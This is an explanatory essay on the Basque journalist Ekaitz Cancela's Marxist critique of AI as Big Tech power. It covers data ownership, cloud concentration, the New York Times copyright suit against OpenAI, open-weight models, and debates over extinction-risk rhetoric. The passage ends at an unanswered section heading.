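# Ekaitz Cancela's critique of artificial intelligence as concentrated corporate power

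## Who is Ekaitz Cancela, and where does his critique come from?

Ekaitz Cancela Rodríguez, born in Barakaldo in 1993, is a Basque journalist and essayist who writes in Spanish about technology and capitalism. His main subject is the power of Big Tech (the few largest technology companies, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), and he treats artificial intelligence as one part of that power. He objects to who owns AI, whose work goes into it and whom it serves, but not to the technology itself. According to *La inteligencia artificial no es inteligente ni es artificial*, an interview in La Voz, a newspaper from Córdoba, Argentina, he considers himself above all a "techno-optimist".

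In interviews since 2023 he has also commented on ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound after learning from large collections of human work, known as training data. Developers also need compute, the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model. Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download and run on their own machines. Cancela asks who owns the data, compute and parameters.

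### Career and affiliations

Cancela trained in journalism, advertising and public relations, and also studied the philosophy of history. According to *Ekaitz Cancela*, an author note from the bookseller Herder, his articles appear regularly in El Salto and La Marea, two left-wing Spanish outlets. The note says his first book, published in 2016, was about the side effects of the TTIP, the trade agreement the European Union and the United States were then negotiating. By late 2018 he was writing about digital politics. In an El Salto article that November, he compared two new books on the digital future, one by Juan Carlos Monedero, an intellectual of the left-wing party Podemos, and the other by José María Aznar, a former conservative prime minister.

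Akal published Cancela's *Despertar del sueño tecnológico* ("Waking from the technological dream") in 2019. He told La Marea, for its profile *Ekaitz Cancela* (2019), that he spent two years on the book, starting in Brussels and finishing in Madrid. According to the profile, his grandfather worked in the blast furnaces of Bilbao and had to retire early when Spanish heavy industry began to fail. He then opened a small household-appliance shop, which Cancela's father took over and which now struggles against Amazon. The interviewer takes this history as a key to the book, understandably, since Cancela attacks the companies the shop has to compete with.

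His next book, *Utopías digitales* (2023), was the first original title from Verso Libros, a cooperative publisher he helped set up. The Argentine edition (Cancela, 2024) adds long opening notes on freedom. Navarro Ruiz (2023), a reviewer at the Complutense University of Madrid, counts him among the leading Spanish-language writers on digital technology, society and power.

Cancela's institutional ties run mostly through the Belarusian technology critic Evgeny Morozov. In April 2023 Planas Bou (2023), interviewing Cancela for the newspaper El Periódico, introduced him as an editor at The Syllabus, a service promoted by Morozov that selects and recommends reading. He was also a doctoral student at the Open University of Catalonia, studying how the state changes in the digital age. La Voz still described him as an editor after the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and added that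 he belonged to the Center for the Advancement of Infrastructural Imagination, the Amsterdam foundation that publishes The Syllabus. The Syllabus' *Transparency* lists four executive directors on the foundation's board: Morozov, Cancela, Marco Ferri and a fiduciary company. The page is undated, so the directorship is his last recorded post but is not confirmed for late 2026. The publishing connection has lasted. Casas (2026) reviews Morozov's book on Salvador Allende's digital socialism in Chile, which Verso Libros published in 2025. Cancela is Morozov's colleague and translator, and a founder of Verso Libros, which is relevant when he praises Morozov's ideas.

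### Technology from the side of production

In *Despertar*, Cancela asks what Big Tech companies make with the data they collect, and who owns the equipment. A more familiar complaint starts from the user. It is that the companies track people and sell their attention to advertisers, and the proposed cure is stronger privacy law or less intrusive apps.

Smart speakers illustrate the difference between objecting to surveillance and objecting to corporate ownership. When Grodira (2019), in an interview for the newspaper Público, brought up the book's chapter on AI, Cancela asked whether Google and Amazon want to spy on him or to refine voice recognition that they can later sell as a cloud service. A law that kept every recording confidential would largely solve the problem of eavesdropping, but it would do little about households supplying the raw material for an industrial product that somebody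 else owns. Cancela is impatient with activists who consider only consumers' concerns, and he mocked those whose highest ambition is to use Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity.

Cancela's critique draws on historical materialism, the theory of Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. It holds that the way a society produces what it lives on, and above all who owns the means of producing it, explains much about its laws, politics and ideas. Marxists call the economic side the base and the rest the superstructure. Cancela amends this with the German critic Walter Benjamin's view that the superstructure expresses the base without simply mirroring it. Both influences show in the book's references. In *Ensoñaciones algorítmicas*, an academic review, Nevado Encinas (2020) counted 97 mentions of Benjamin, 66 of Marx and about 64 of Morozov.

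Cancela's main example is journalism, his own trade. Newspaper companies used to own their printing presses. They gave up the presses when they moved online, and he argues that Google and Facebook came to own the digital equivalent, the machinery through which articles reach readers. The newspapers survived, but their publishers no longer controlled the means of producing and distributing their own information. He says reporters now write faster and spend more of their day fitting articles to the search engine, which somewhat lowers the articles' quality. He told La Marea that Facebook wanted articles that spread quickly, and changed its algorithm once it had enough of them. He said the outlets hurt included Playground, a Spanish outlet that dismissed more than 60 journalists at the start of 2019, and BuzzFeed, which closed its Spanish edition that January.

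Media layoffs have several causes, and a handful of closures cannot prove that one algorithm change produced them. But the dependence is real, and the steps from ownership to working conditions to the finished article are concrete enough to check. Cancela pushes the argument too far in places. He said it makes no difference whether Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the Washington Post, decides what the paper prints, because deciding its technology policy is enough to have won. But it surely matters to a paper's editors whether the owner kills a story.

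The book's ninth chapter applies the method to what Cancela calls the myth of capitalist AI. He told Grodira that AI is not a magical creation and that several kinds of exploitation lie behind its development. This idea also explains the book's cover, which shows an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a person hidden inside.

### What the review praises and faults

Juan Luis Nevado Encinas, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, published the most searching response to the book, which he admires but judges strictly. He calls it a pioneering work in Spain, one of the first to treat digital technology as a political and structural question, and ranks Cancela above most of the country's critical journalists. He thinks the book is strongest as history, when Cancela traces digital capitalism from the 1973 oil crisis through the American state's Cold War spending on communications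 to the 2008 financial crisis. He also values its emphasis on production as a needed counterweight to the many books that look only at consumption.

He found the book far too long for its premises and exhaustingly repetitive, with confused chapters and concepts that Cancela uses before introducing them. Grodira was friendlier but also noted the long subordinate clauses, the lack of an editor, and the 407 footnotes in 444 pages.

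Nevado Encinas's theoretical objections matter more. He finds some economic determinism in the book, as if ownership decided everything and culture merely followed. He also thinks Cancela overestimates how deliberately the platforms' owners built their dominance. In his view, the process reinforces itself, and the people who started it are caught up in its effects like everyone else. He concludes that if the system comes to run on its own logic, it will matter little who owns it. This challenges the core of Cancela's position, because the remedy he wants is a change of owner. Cancela had already rejected the general idea in the book, where he criticised the French philosopher Michel Foucault for caring too little about who holds power.

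Neither of them settles the question, which probably has no general answer. A public body that ranked articles by clicks would get much the same rubbish as a private one. But a public body that sold no advertising would have less reason to rank by clicks, so the results depend on both ownership and design.

Nevado Encinas also doubts the title's promise, because telling readers who owns the technology does not by itself organise or even persuade them. He thought Cancela had glimpsed a way out but had not defined it. *Utopías digitales* is partly an attempt to define it, with proposals for public and collective technology. When Grodira interviewed Cancela again in May 2023, for La Marea's *El primer Marx estaba más cerca de Rosalía que de Stalin*, Cancela said that denouncing capitalism was not enough. Asked whether anything escapes digital capitalism, he said that in the first book he would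 have answered no, following the Frankfurt School, the German critical theorists who saw commerce absorbing all of culture. Now he would say that everything escapes it, because people had the impulse to share or argue long before platforms made money from it.

### The debt to Morozov

Morozov had a considerable influence on that change. His best-known idea is "solutionism", the habit of treating social and political problems as if an app could solve them. Cancela uses the term throughout his later work and credits Morozov for it. The closest record of their exchange of ideas is a lecture Morozov gave on 15 December 2020. Cancela and Aitor Jiménez translated it and wrote an introduction, and it was published as Morozov's *Capitalismo digital, ¿cuáles son las posibles salidas?* (2021).

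Morozov begins his own argument by warning against the phrase "digital capitalism" where it suggests a new system with its own laws. He argues that Uber's fares were low because investors covered part of the cost, not because its software was efficient, as the company would like people to believe. In his account, investors had a lot of idle money after the crisis of 2007 and 2008, bonds paid almost nothing and manufacturing looked risky, so the money went into firms like Uber, which spent billions of dollars a year subsidising cheap rides. Morozov also says that the left falls back on regulation, which he considers a defensive programme, because it has no picture of a non-capitalist future. He had himself been drawn for a time to the idea of planning an economy with big data, but by 2020 he doubted that it could work as a political project.

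In their introduction, Cancela and Jiménez single out what they call the "mode of discovery" as what they think is new. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had defended the market as a way to discover things no planner could know in advance, such as what people want or which methods work. Morozov, as his translators present him, agrees that a society needs such a process but denies that it has to be a market. He also thinks that Marxists who speak only of production have missed half the problem. People generate data while they chat, travel or look for a restaurant, little of which is work in the ordinary sense, and companies turn the data into assets for their algorithms and AI systems to process. Cancela and Jiménez concede that the lecture is abstract and lacks clarity. They predict that its ideas will spread around the world and inspire revolts, but allow that this may take more optimism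 than Morozov has.

Cancela already held some of these views in August 2019, when he told Grodira that Uber and WeWork were a Ponzi scheme, kept alive because capital has to circulate, and that splitting Facebook in three would only tie users to three platforms instead of one. The idea of discovery appears later, in the 2024 notes to *Utopías digitales*, where Cancela cites Morozov's complaint that a socialism which only plans for people's needs is too "modernist and rationalist" and cannot produce anything new. He argues that the left has neglected creativity and handed the word "freedom" to the right.

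This sits a little awkwardly beside the first book, in which Cancela traced every question back to production. Here he borrows from a theory in which production is too narrow a category. He still asks about ownership, but he also asks what people might invent or learn with tools they owned. The openly communist programme is Cancela's own, and nothing in the lecture commits Morozov to it.

### How much of his work is about AI

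Cancela writes little about AI in his books. *Despertar* has one chapter on it. In *Utopías digitales*, only the third of nine chapter titles mentions AI. That title promises a "socialist artificial intelligence", and the chapter opens with the chip shortage of 2021, the German car industry and Europe's dependence on Asian factories. The other chapters cover undersea cables, data centres, cities and global warming. In the 2024 notes, he mentions AI only in passing, mainly to say that in its present form, under the control of warlords, it will never give the popular classes a means of expression.

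He is more direct in conversation. Planas Bou asked him a few questions about AI, and Cancela brought up ChatGPT himself. La Marea asked one question about AI and imagination, and the interview in La Voz is almost entirely about AI. Cancela wrote the 2019 chapter with voice and face recognition in mind, more than three years before ChatGPT existed. He was judging a product less than five months old when he told Planas Bou in April 2023 that the promised democratisation of AI amounted to Google with a slightly more advanced function.

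## How does he think a few companies come to control AI?

Cancela's argument is spread across an interview and two papers he co-wrote. In outline, he argues that writers, artists and other creative workers make the material that AI models learn from, but are not paid for it. Technology companies treat the data they collect as their property. Would-be competitors can't match these companies' data centres or funding, so they rent from them, and governments that have cut their own budgets do the same. Cancela applies only the beginning of this argument to AI in particular. The rest is mostly about cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over the internet, and the fullest version of the argument dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

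### Unpaid work and the New York Times suit

Cancela told La Voz after a science event in Córdoba that much of AI relies on the free work of journalists, writers, artists and musicians, and that the people whose work trains the models get nothing in return. This was the first reason he gave for calling AI neither intelligent nor artificial. The interview is undated but took place between December 2023 and November 2025.

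"Free work" fits some of these people better than others. An illustrator who posts drawings online may never earn anything from them. A New York Times reporter earns a salary, but nobody paid to train a model on the reporter's articles. The newspaper is demanding payment for that use, and its reporters may or may not get a share.

When the interviewer brought up the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, Cancela said the newspaper had proved that much of ChatGPT's training data came from its pages. No court has found this. The Times alleges that OpenAI copied millions of its articles, but those could still be a small part of the models' training data.

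The dispute is now mainly about whether such copying is lawful. A dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide, without a trial, whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft say the models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the resulting products compete with their own. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, and the question was still undecided in the middle of that month.

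The Trump administration backed OpenAI, according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did too, so the dispute is not simply between creators and corporations. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither party. It thinks the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably goes too far when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

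Cancela treats the suit as evidence of exploitation, but it is much weaker evidence of concentration. If Stein decides that training is fair use, a small developer may copy the same articles as OpenAI. If he decides that it is not, developers will need licences, which the richest can most easily afford. A win for the Times could therefore get publishers paid while making the largest companies harder to challenge.

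### Whose property is the data?

Cancela therefore offers another reason why the benefits go to so few companies, which is that they own the data. He told La Voz that data must stop being the property of Silicon Valley and proposed treating it as a common good. Besides books and articles, he included the data that sensors, he said, now extract from practically every human setting, from traffic conditions to pupils' performance at school.

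Cancela does not distinguish here between creative work and the private records companies collect from their users, and his talk of property fits the records much better. Competitors cannot copy the searches people type into Google or the recordings a smart speaker sends to Amazon, because only the company that runs the service has them. OpenAI does not come to own a newspaper article by training on it, and other companies can copy the same article.

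Cancela and Jiménez (2022) extend the point to digital technology in general in *Europe's Third Way to Technological Sovereignty. A Critique*, a paper written for transform! europe, the political foundation of the Party of the European Left. They argue that data has become the asset companies need to dominate fields from health to defence. A region lets companies extract data about its people, and its public bodies later pay for services that depend on that data. They give European privacy law some credit for attacking this business model, but doubt that any regulation can control it while the companies' sources of profit stay intact.

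### Data centres and money

Cancela and Jiménez explain the companies' hold over competitors with an idea from the economist Anwar Shaikh. In any industry, the firms with the lowest costs set the standard, and the others must adopt their methods or fall behind. For a European software company that needs computing power, renting from Amazon is usually cheaper than building a data centre. Renting keeps the company in business, but each payment helps Amazon build more data centres. Cancela and Jiménez expect little from competition law because a company that has paid a fine still has the lowest costs.

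Cancela and Jiménez support this with market shares from 2019. Amazon had 39 per cent of the world's public cloud, Microsoft 19 per cent, Google 9 per cent and China's Alibaba 5 per cent. Together the four had 72 per cent, up from 57 per cent at the start of 2016. More recently, the Oxford Internet Institute, citing the market analysts Synergy Research Group, put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at around 65 to 70 per cent of European cloud infrastructure, and said that concentration had deepened over the past five years. The global and European figures do not show a trend by themselves because they cover different markets. Cloud share is also only a rough guide to who controls the compute behind AI, because some developers train models on their own machines. Still, Cancela and Jiménez were right that the concentration would last.

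Other numbers in the paper need checking before anyone quotes them. It gives the European Commission's fine on Google in the shopping case as 2.4 million euros, when it was 2.42 billion. It reports that French start-ups raised 279 billion euros in half a year, but ranks France behind Britain, which raised 5.3 billion. It puts the research spending of the five largest Silicon Valley companies at 57 billion euros a year and implies that Amazon alone spends 35 billion, which would leave surprisingly little for the other four. These problems don't invalidate the argument about costs.

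The part about finance is less developed. Cancela and Jiménez say that sovereign wealth funds, asset managers, banks and consultancies can steer the technological development of whole nations. Their main example, France, does involve AI. Emmanuel Macron's government set aside 1.5 billion euros for AI up to the end of 2022, including 700 million for research, and courted private investors for French start-ups. Cancela and Jiménez object that the plan was to use public help to gather data in French companies, and never to make AI a shared resource. This objection concerns who receives the money, but it does not explain how finance keeps newcomers out, and the same pages describe record fundraising by French start-ups.

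### Governments as customers

Cancela and Jiménez trace the public sector's dependence on technology companies to the eurozone's spending rules and the austerity that followed the 2008 crisis. Governments on Europe's periphery could not afford to build digital systems, so they bought them. Cancela and Jiménez argue that these countries modernised only by connecting themselves to Silicon Valley. They add that the ministers who signed Spain's digital agenda were also privatising public companies and cutting university budgets.

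Their most telling example is France's use of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for the CIA. France's domestic intelligence agency hired the company after the attacks that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. The first contract ran for three years, and the agency renewed it because, as it admitted, no French product could do the job. France had come to depend on a foreign company in a service where a state would most want to avoid doing so. But this dependence need not be permanent. They cite a report in which the head of Thales, a French defence company, estimated that a French alternative would take two years to make.

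Airbus fits the theory less well because it was not a government ministry short of money. It gave Palantir the data from its A350 airliner programme, and by the authors' own account production rose, quality problems fell and the company saved a great deal of money. Austerity does not explain why Airbus bought the product, since it did so because the product worked.

The paper ends with Gaia-X, a plan that Germany and France launched in 2019 for a European network of cloud services. Its purpose was digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or community to run and govern the digital systems it depends on. Yet its website listed Palantir, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM among the first members. Scaleway, a French cloud company, left in 2021 in protest at the influence of American and Chinese firms. Cancela and Jiménez think this shows that European companies want access to American technology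 more than independence from it. The membership list is good evidence for that, at least for the companies that stayed.

In *Spanish Fake Sovereignty*, which first appeared online in 2023, Cancela and Goikoetxea (2025) examine Spanish government plans for AI and other policy areas, including "Digital Spain 2025", "Spain 2050" and the "National Artificial Intelligence Strategy". The government presents these plans as a new form of sovereign power. Cancela and Goikoetxea argue that carrying them out means handing legal, social, financial and economic powers to private corporations. They say this process has made Spain an incipient "digital colony", where companies mine data and keep society under surveillance. They tie this to Spain's treatment of its minority nations, which they say has included discrimination and repressive policing.

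Cancela and Jiménez point out that two American companies, IBM and Oracle, won more than half, by value, of the contracts that Spain's national supercomputing centre needed to build its first supercomputer, which was supposed to help guarantee European independence. The contracts show that Spain's domestic industry is weak, but they don't make the country a "colony", because Spanish governments signed them and can let them lapse, which a colony could never do. Transatlantic trade is also lopsided, though not colonial. According to the 2022 paper, in 2018 the United States sold Europe 213 billion dollars' worth of services that can be delivered digitally and bought 120 billion dollars' worth. Germany is the largest European exporter of such services, so Spain's own position may be worse than the average.

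### Rikap on the control of knowledge

None of these texts explains in detail how a large company gains control of AI research, so the account that follows is Cecilia Rikap's, not Cancela's. Rikap works at University College London and at Conicet, Argentina's national research council. *Inteligencia artificial* (Rikap, 2023) draws on more than 50 interviews about large companies and on a study of who presents papers at the main AI conferences.

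On Rikap's account, a newcomer can succeed and still be under an older company's influence. Her best example is Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 Microsoft invested one billion dollars in OpenAI and received exclusive access to the language model it was developing. OpenAI got to use Microsoft's cloud, which it needed to train models of that size. According to Rikap, Microsoft could now influence OpenAI's priorities, and it pressed for the interface that became ChatGPT. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive said that a start-up led the field, but left out that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI, the start-up in question.

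Rikap also describes how academics produce knowledge jointly with companies, which then make the money from it. Cancela barely discusses academic work, and in his interview he mentions universities mainly as a source of reliable public data that he would like models to learn from. Rikap found about 100 universities with at least one AI researcher who also had a post at a large American technology company, most often Google or Microsoft. She cites a study of more than 60,000 AI researchers, 8 per cent of whom had moved from universities to industry. At NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on machine learning, Google supplied nine of the 39 members of the organising committee, which gives it influence over the field but hardly control of it.

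Rikap's account also ties the argument about unpaid work more closely to concentration. People who use ChatGPT produce new data with every question, and OpenAI can use that data to improve the model. Rikap observes that these models get better with use, whereas most machines wear out, and this helps whoever already has the most users. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, likewise suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in one technical area, potentially by training directly on user feedback.

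### What downloadable models change

In 2023 Rikap described the freely available rivals to ChatGPT as less advanced. They still are, but not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

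The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But even ten months is a short lead for companies said to own the means of production. Moreover, neither Moonshot nor Anthropic is one of the Big Tech companies Cancela means.

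A company that releases its model's weights for free gives up several powers over the model's users. A ministry that downloads Kimi can keep its documents on its own servers and adapt the model to its own work. Moonshot, Kimi's maker, cannot later raise the price or switch the model off. If the ministry prefers to pay someone else to run the model, it can choose between competing hosts. This addresses the French agency's problem of having no alternative.

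The ministry still needs machines to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the model fills 1.5 terabytes, about as much memory as 94 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Running it at a useful speed takes racks of specialised chips, and a public body that has none will probably rent them, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Training a successor takes far more computing power, so users also depend on Moonshot's willingness to keep paying for new models and giving them away.

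Rikap had noticed that large companies sometimes publish code when this does not threaten their lead. Outsiders improve the code, and the companies combine it with knowledge they keep secret. Amazon's position with Ergo is partly similar, because it lets anyone download the model and also runs one of the largest businesses renting out computers that people can use to run it.

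## Why does he distrust the industry's account of AI?

Cancela thinks technology companies present AI as a machine that works by itself and that they alone invented. He has objected to this story since 2019, first with an image from the history of chess and later with a slogan.

### The person inside the machine

The automaton on the cover of *Despertar* is the Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. It was a wooden cabinet with a doll that played chess and won. A person hidden in the cabinet directed the doll, but spectators believed it moved the pieces by itself. Cancela told La Marea in 2019 that the doll had fooled even Napoleon.

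He used the Turk to describe how people see digital technology now. The tools seem to work by magic, so people do not ask what economic interests shaped them, or what the same algorithms and data could do if they served everyone.

Nevado Encinas points out that the image comes from Walter Benjamin. In Benjamin's theses on history, the doll stands for historical materialism and the hidden player for theology. *Poder y política de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Cabrera Altieri, Rovira Sancho and Carrasco-Campos, 2025) applies the image to AI. There, the hidden player is capital, which moves everything and makes people believe that it is bound to win.

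Cancela's remarks allow for either a worker or an owner inside the cabinet. The audience would owe a worker recognition and probably wages, but if an owner is inside, it should ask who ought to be directing the machine.

The image of the hidden worker fits part of the AI industry but fits a trained model less well. Cabrera Altieri and colleagues mention the cheap labour behind digital systems and the unseen people who review content for the platforms, and Amazon named its online marketplace for small paid tasks Mechanical Turk. But the original Turk needed a person inside to make each move, while a model keeps working after the people who wrote its training data have finished. An ordinary chess program can now beat anyone who could have hidden in the cabinet.

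### Neither intelligent nor artificial

When La Voz later asked Cancela whether AI helped or hindered communication, he began by saying that AI was neither intelligent nor artificial. The only reason he gave was that its training data contained unpaid creative work.

Unpaid work is a reasonable basis for denying that AI is artificial, since people made what it learned from, but it is irrelevant to whether AI is intelligent. OpenAI's models would be just as capable if the company paid every writer and illustrator.

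Kate Crawford, an Australian researcher, had used almost the same phrase in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), with the adjectives the other way round. Cancela did not mention her in the interview. She says AI is not artificial because it takes minerals, fuel and human labour to make, and not intelligent because it cannot discern anything without extensive training or rules that people have set. Her larger subject is power, and Cabrera Altieri and colleagues quote her view that AI systems serve interests that were already dominant.

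Cancela himself supplied an objection to even Crawford's second reason. In May 2023 he told La Marea about Morozov's remark that human intelligence is itself artificial, because it needs cultural institutions to work. If that is right, learning from other people cannot disqualify a machine, since a student who learns from library books also depends on other people's work.

In the same answer, Cancela agreed with Andrew Scheps, a sound engineer who has mixed records for Adele and the Red Hot Chili Peppers, that AI cannot create anything new. He added that AI lacks people's spontaneity and, even more so, their creativity. He said the first Soviet cyberneticists knew that electronic computers could not take over the brain's tasks because the two have qualitatively different structures, and he asked whether planes or cars had replaced human legs.

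The comparison weakens his argument. A car is built nothing like a leg, yet cars have replaced a great deal of walking. A machine can do a task differently from a person, so a difference in structure cannot show what AI will be unable to do.

By late 2026 the claim that AI can create nothing new is wrong. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since then, so the training data contained no proof for a model to copy.

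AI has also improved quickly at more ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge an AI system's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best system then scored 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It still fell short on more than half of the projects, so a client could not safely rely on it for everything. But Cancela's 2023 description of ChatGPT as a slightly more advanced Google no longer fits systems like this one.

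His point about labour still holds, because a higher score brings no payment to the people whose work the model learned from. It is probably more pressing now, since an illustrator whose drawings helped to train a model may lose commissions to it. Cancela's worries about employment also depend on AI being capable, because a program that could do nothing creative would be little threat to a musician. He told Grodira in 2019 that people would end up on the street once technology cut the costs of production, and he told La Voz that models should serve society instead of ending its jobs.

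The Spanish sociologist César Rendueles avoids this difficulty. A fetish, in the Marxist sense, is a thing whose power seems to be its own but comes from relations between people. In Desde Abajo's *César Rendueles*, an undated interview, he says that we can stop treating something as a fetish without denying its power, by seeing which social processes give it that power. On those terms, Cancela could accept everything AI did in 2026 and still ask who directs it.

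### How the platforms failed the press

Much of Cancela's distrust comes from what happened to journalism, his own trade. He told La Voz that it has had a severe financial problem since the 2008 crisis, and that Google, Facebook and their algorithms appeared as a solution. In his view, they created more problems than they solved. They brought in fake news, and whatever attracted the most clicks came to seem true, at the expense of articles that reporters had checked or spent longer on. AI now takes in the material that accumulated online, much of it false. He concludes that AI in its present form cannot repair the damage, and he would rather train it on public archives.

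The press was already in trouble before the platforms arrived, though they were a poor remedy. Advertisers had begun to leave print before 2008. Cancela was harsher about newspapers in *Despertar*. In a passage that Nevado Encinas quotes, he wrote that they had long accepted spreading lies and deceit through advertising in return for private subsidies. He also distrusted the word "post-truth", which he thought made any challenge to the established truth look like a step towards chaos and violence. By that account, the platforms did not introduce falsehood into journalism, as he later suggested, but gave publishers new reasons to print it.

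His argument is weaker when he moves from the platforms to AI. He says that AI "indexes" all this content, which describes a search engine better than a language model. A model learns patterns from its training data rather than looking up stored pages, although a chatbot may also search the web. The model may repeat a falsehood that appears often enough in the data, but the data may also contain the correction, and developers can remove bad sources before training. By Cancela's own account, the data also includes the New York Times, which publishes the sort of checked article he wants to protect.

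So bad material on the web does not alone determine how reliable a model will be, because a lot depends on which material the developer selects and how it trains the model. Cancela still has good reason to complain that outsiders can rarely inspect those choices, just as newspapers could not inspect Facebook's algorithm. He was also right to tell Planas Bou in April 2023 that ChatGPT still gave incorrect answers, and chatbots give them even now.

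### "Technological populism"

In the same conversation with Planas Bou, Cancela called the industry's sales pitch "technological populism", meaning the promise that humanity has reached its highest stage, with unprecedented progress. He finds the promise inflated and the products unambitious. Some technologies can predict diseases, he said, but the companies are telling people that ChatGPT will help them do their homework better. He also thought ChatGPT would not give people more free time and would only let them produce the same rubbish much faster.

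He attributed the timing to the companies' need for a new source of growth. He said Microsoft was using AI to rejuvenate itself because the companies had realised the advertising model might collapse if they relied on it too heavily. This explanation fits Google or Facebook better than Microsoft, which makes most of its money from software and cloud services. A commercial motive is also weak evidence about a product's quality, since companies advertise good products as well as bad ones.

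In his 2024 notes to *Utopías digitales*, Cancela still treated AI as one fashionable label among several. He listed it with blockchain (the technology behind bitcoin) and 5G, and said that the term mattered less than the function. He wrote that none of them would ever be what companies take them for, an instrument for reaching a particular economic goal. This holds for all three as a claim about what technology ought to be for, but the list was already a doubtful guide to what they can do in 2024 and is no help now.

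Cancela also rejects the idea that the companies made themselves. He told Grodira in 2019 that before Silicon Valley's large companies appeared, the United States privatised and liberalised telecommunications to win the Cold War, both militarily and economically. Private firms took over networks that had been under public control and charged people to use them. Silicon Valley then built its business on advertising. In 2023 he added that a state can be an entrepreneur only if it has a very large army that has developed technologies to win its battles.

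He is right about the public money but imprecise about the history. America's main telephone network belonged to a private company, AT&T, for most of the twentieth century. The early internet fits his account better, because the Defense Department paid for its first network and other public bodies paid for later ones. But the government handed the main network over to commercial operators in 1995, after the Cold War ended. Public funding also doesn't show that the companies added little. Many firms could build on the internet, but very few produced a search engine as good as Google's. Given this history, the public has a reasonable claim to some of the profits, which is probably enough for Cancela's purposes.

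### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Some of the most dramatic claims about AI are warnings of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for at least six months. According to El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023), nearly 3,000 people had signed it by early April, including Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who headed the list, had already written that success in creating superhuman intelligence could be the ruin of the human race.

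Cancela did not mention existential risk from AI or the pause letter in his interviews with Planas Bou that April, La Marea that May, or La Voz later.

Other critics of corporate power have argued that such talk helps the companies. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, answered the letter within days. They said it spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds, and that regulators should look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. On this view, the warnings distract people from present harms and also advertise AI, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

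In Spain, the El País opinion article *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also rejected "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and called for action against the companies' abuses. A columnist was still making this argument in Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (September 2026), writing that a "low-intensity" extinction had begun while some people debated how to avoid the apocalypse.

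The industry's leaders have encouraged this suspicion. Diéguez (2026) recalls in *El apocalipsis* that the philosopher Martin Heidegger sounded pessimistic and hostile to technology when he said that only a god could still save us, and observes that Silicon Valley's magnates now say the same.

But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Reassurance can be useful to companies too, because it weakens the case for regulating them. Cristian Canton once led AI work at Meta and now heads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre. In *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026), he says that AI is not going to kill everyone and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. It would be unfair to dismiss his opinion because Meta might welcome it, and just as unfair to dismiss warnings because they might help AI companies.

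Many of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have nothing to sell. Barten and Meindertsma, for example, run campaigns outside the industry, and Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a movement to halt the development of advanced AI. If they are advertising for the companies, they are doing so unintentionally.

The complaint about distraction is harder to dismiss, since newspapers and parliaments have limited time, but campaigners can pursue both concerns at once. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against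 unfair business practices, and they cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

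## What does he mean by public control of AI, and could it work?

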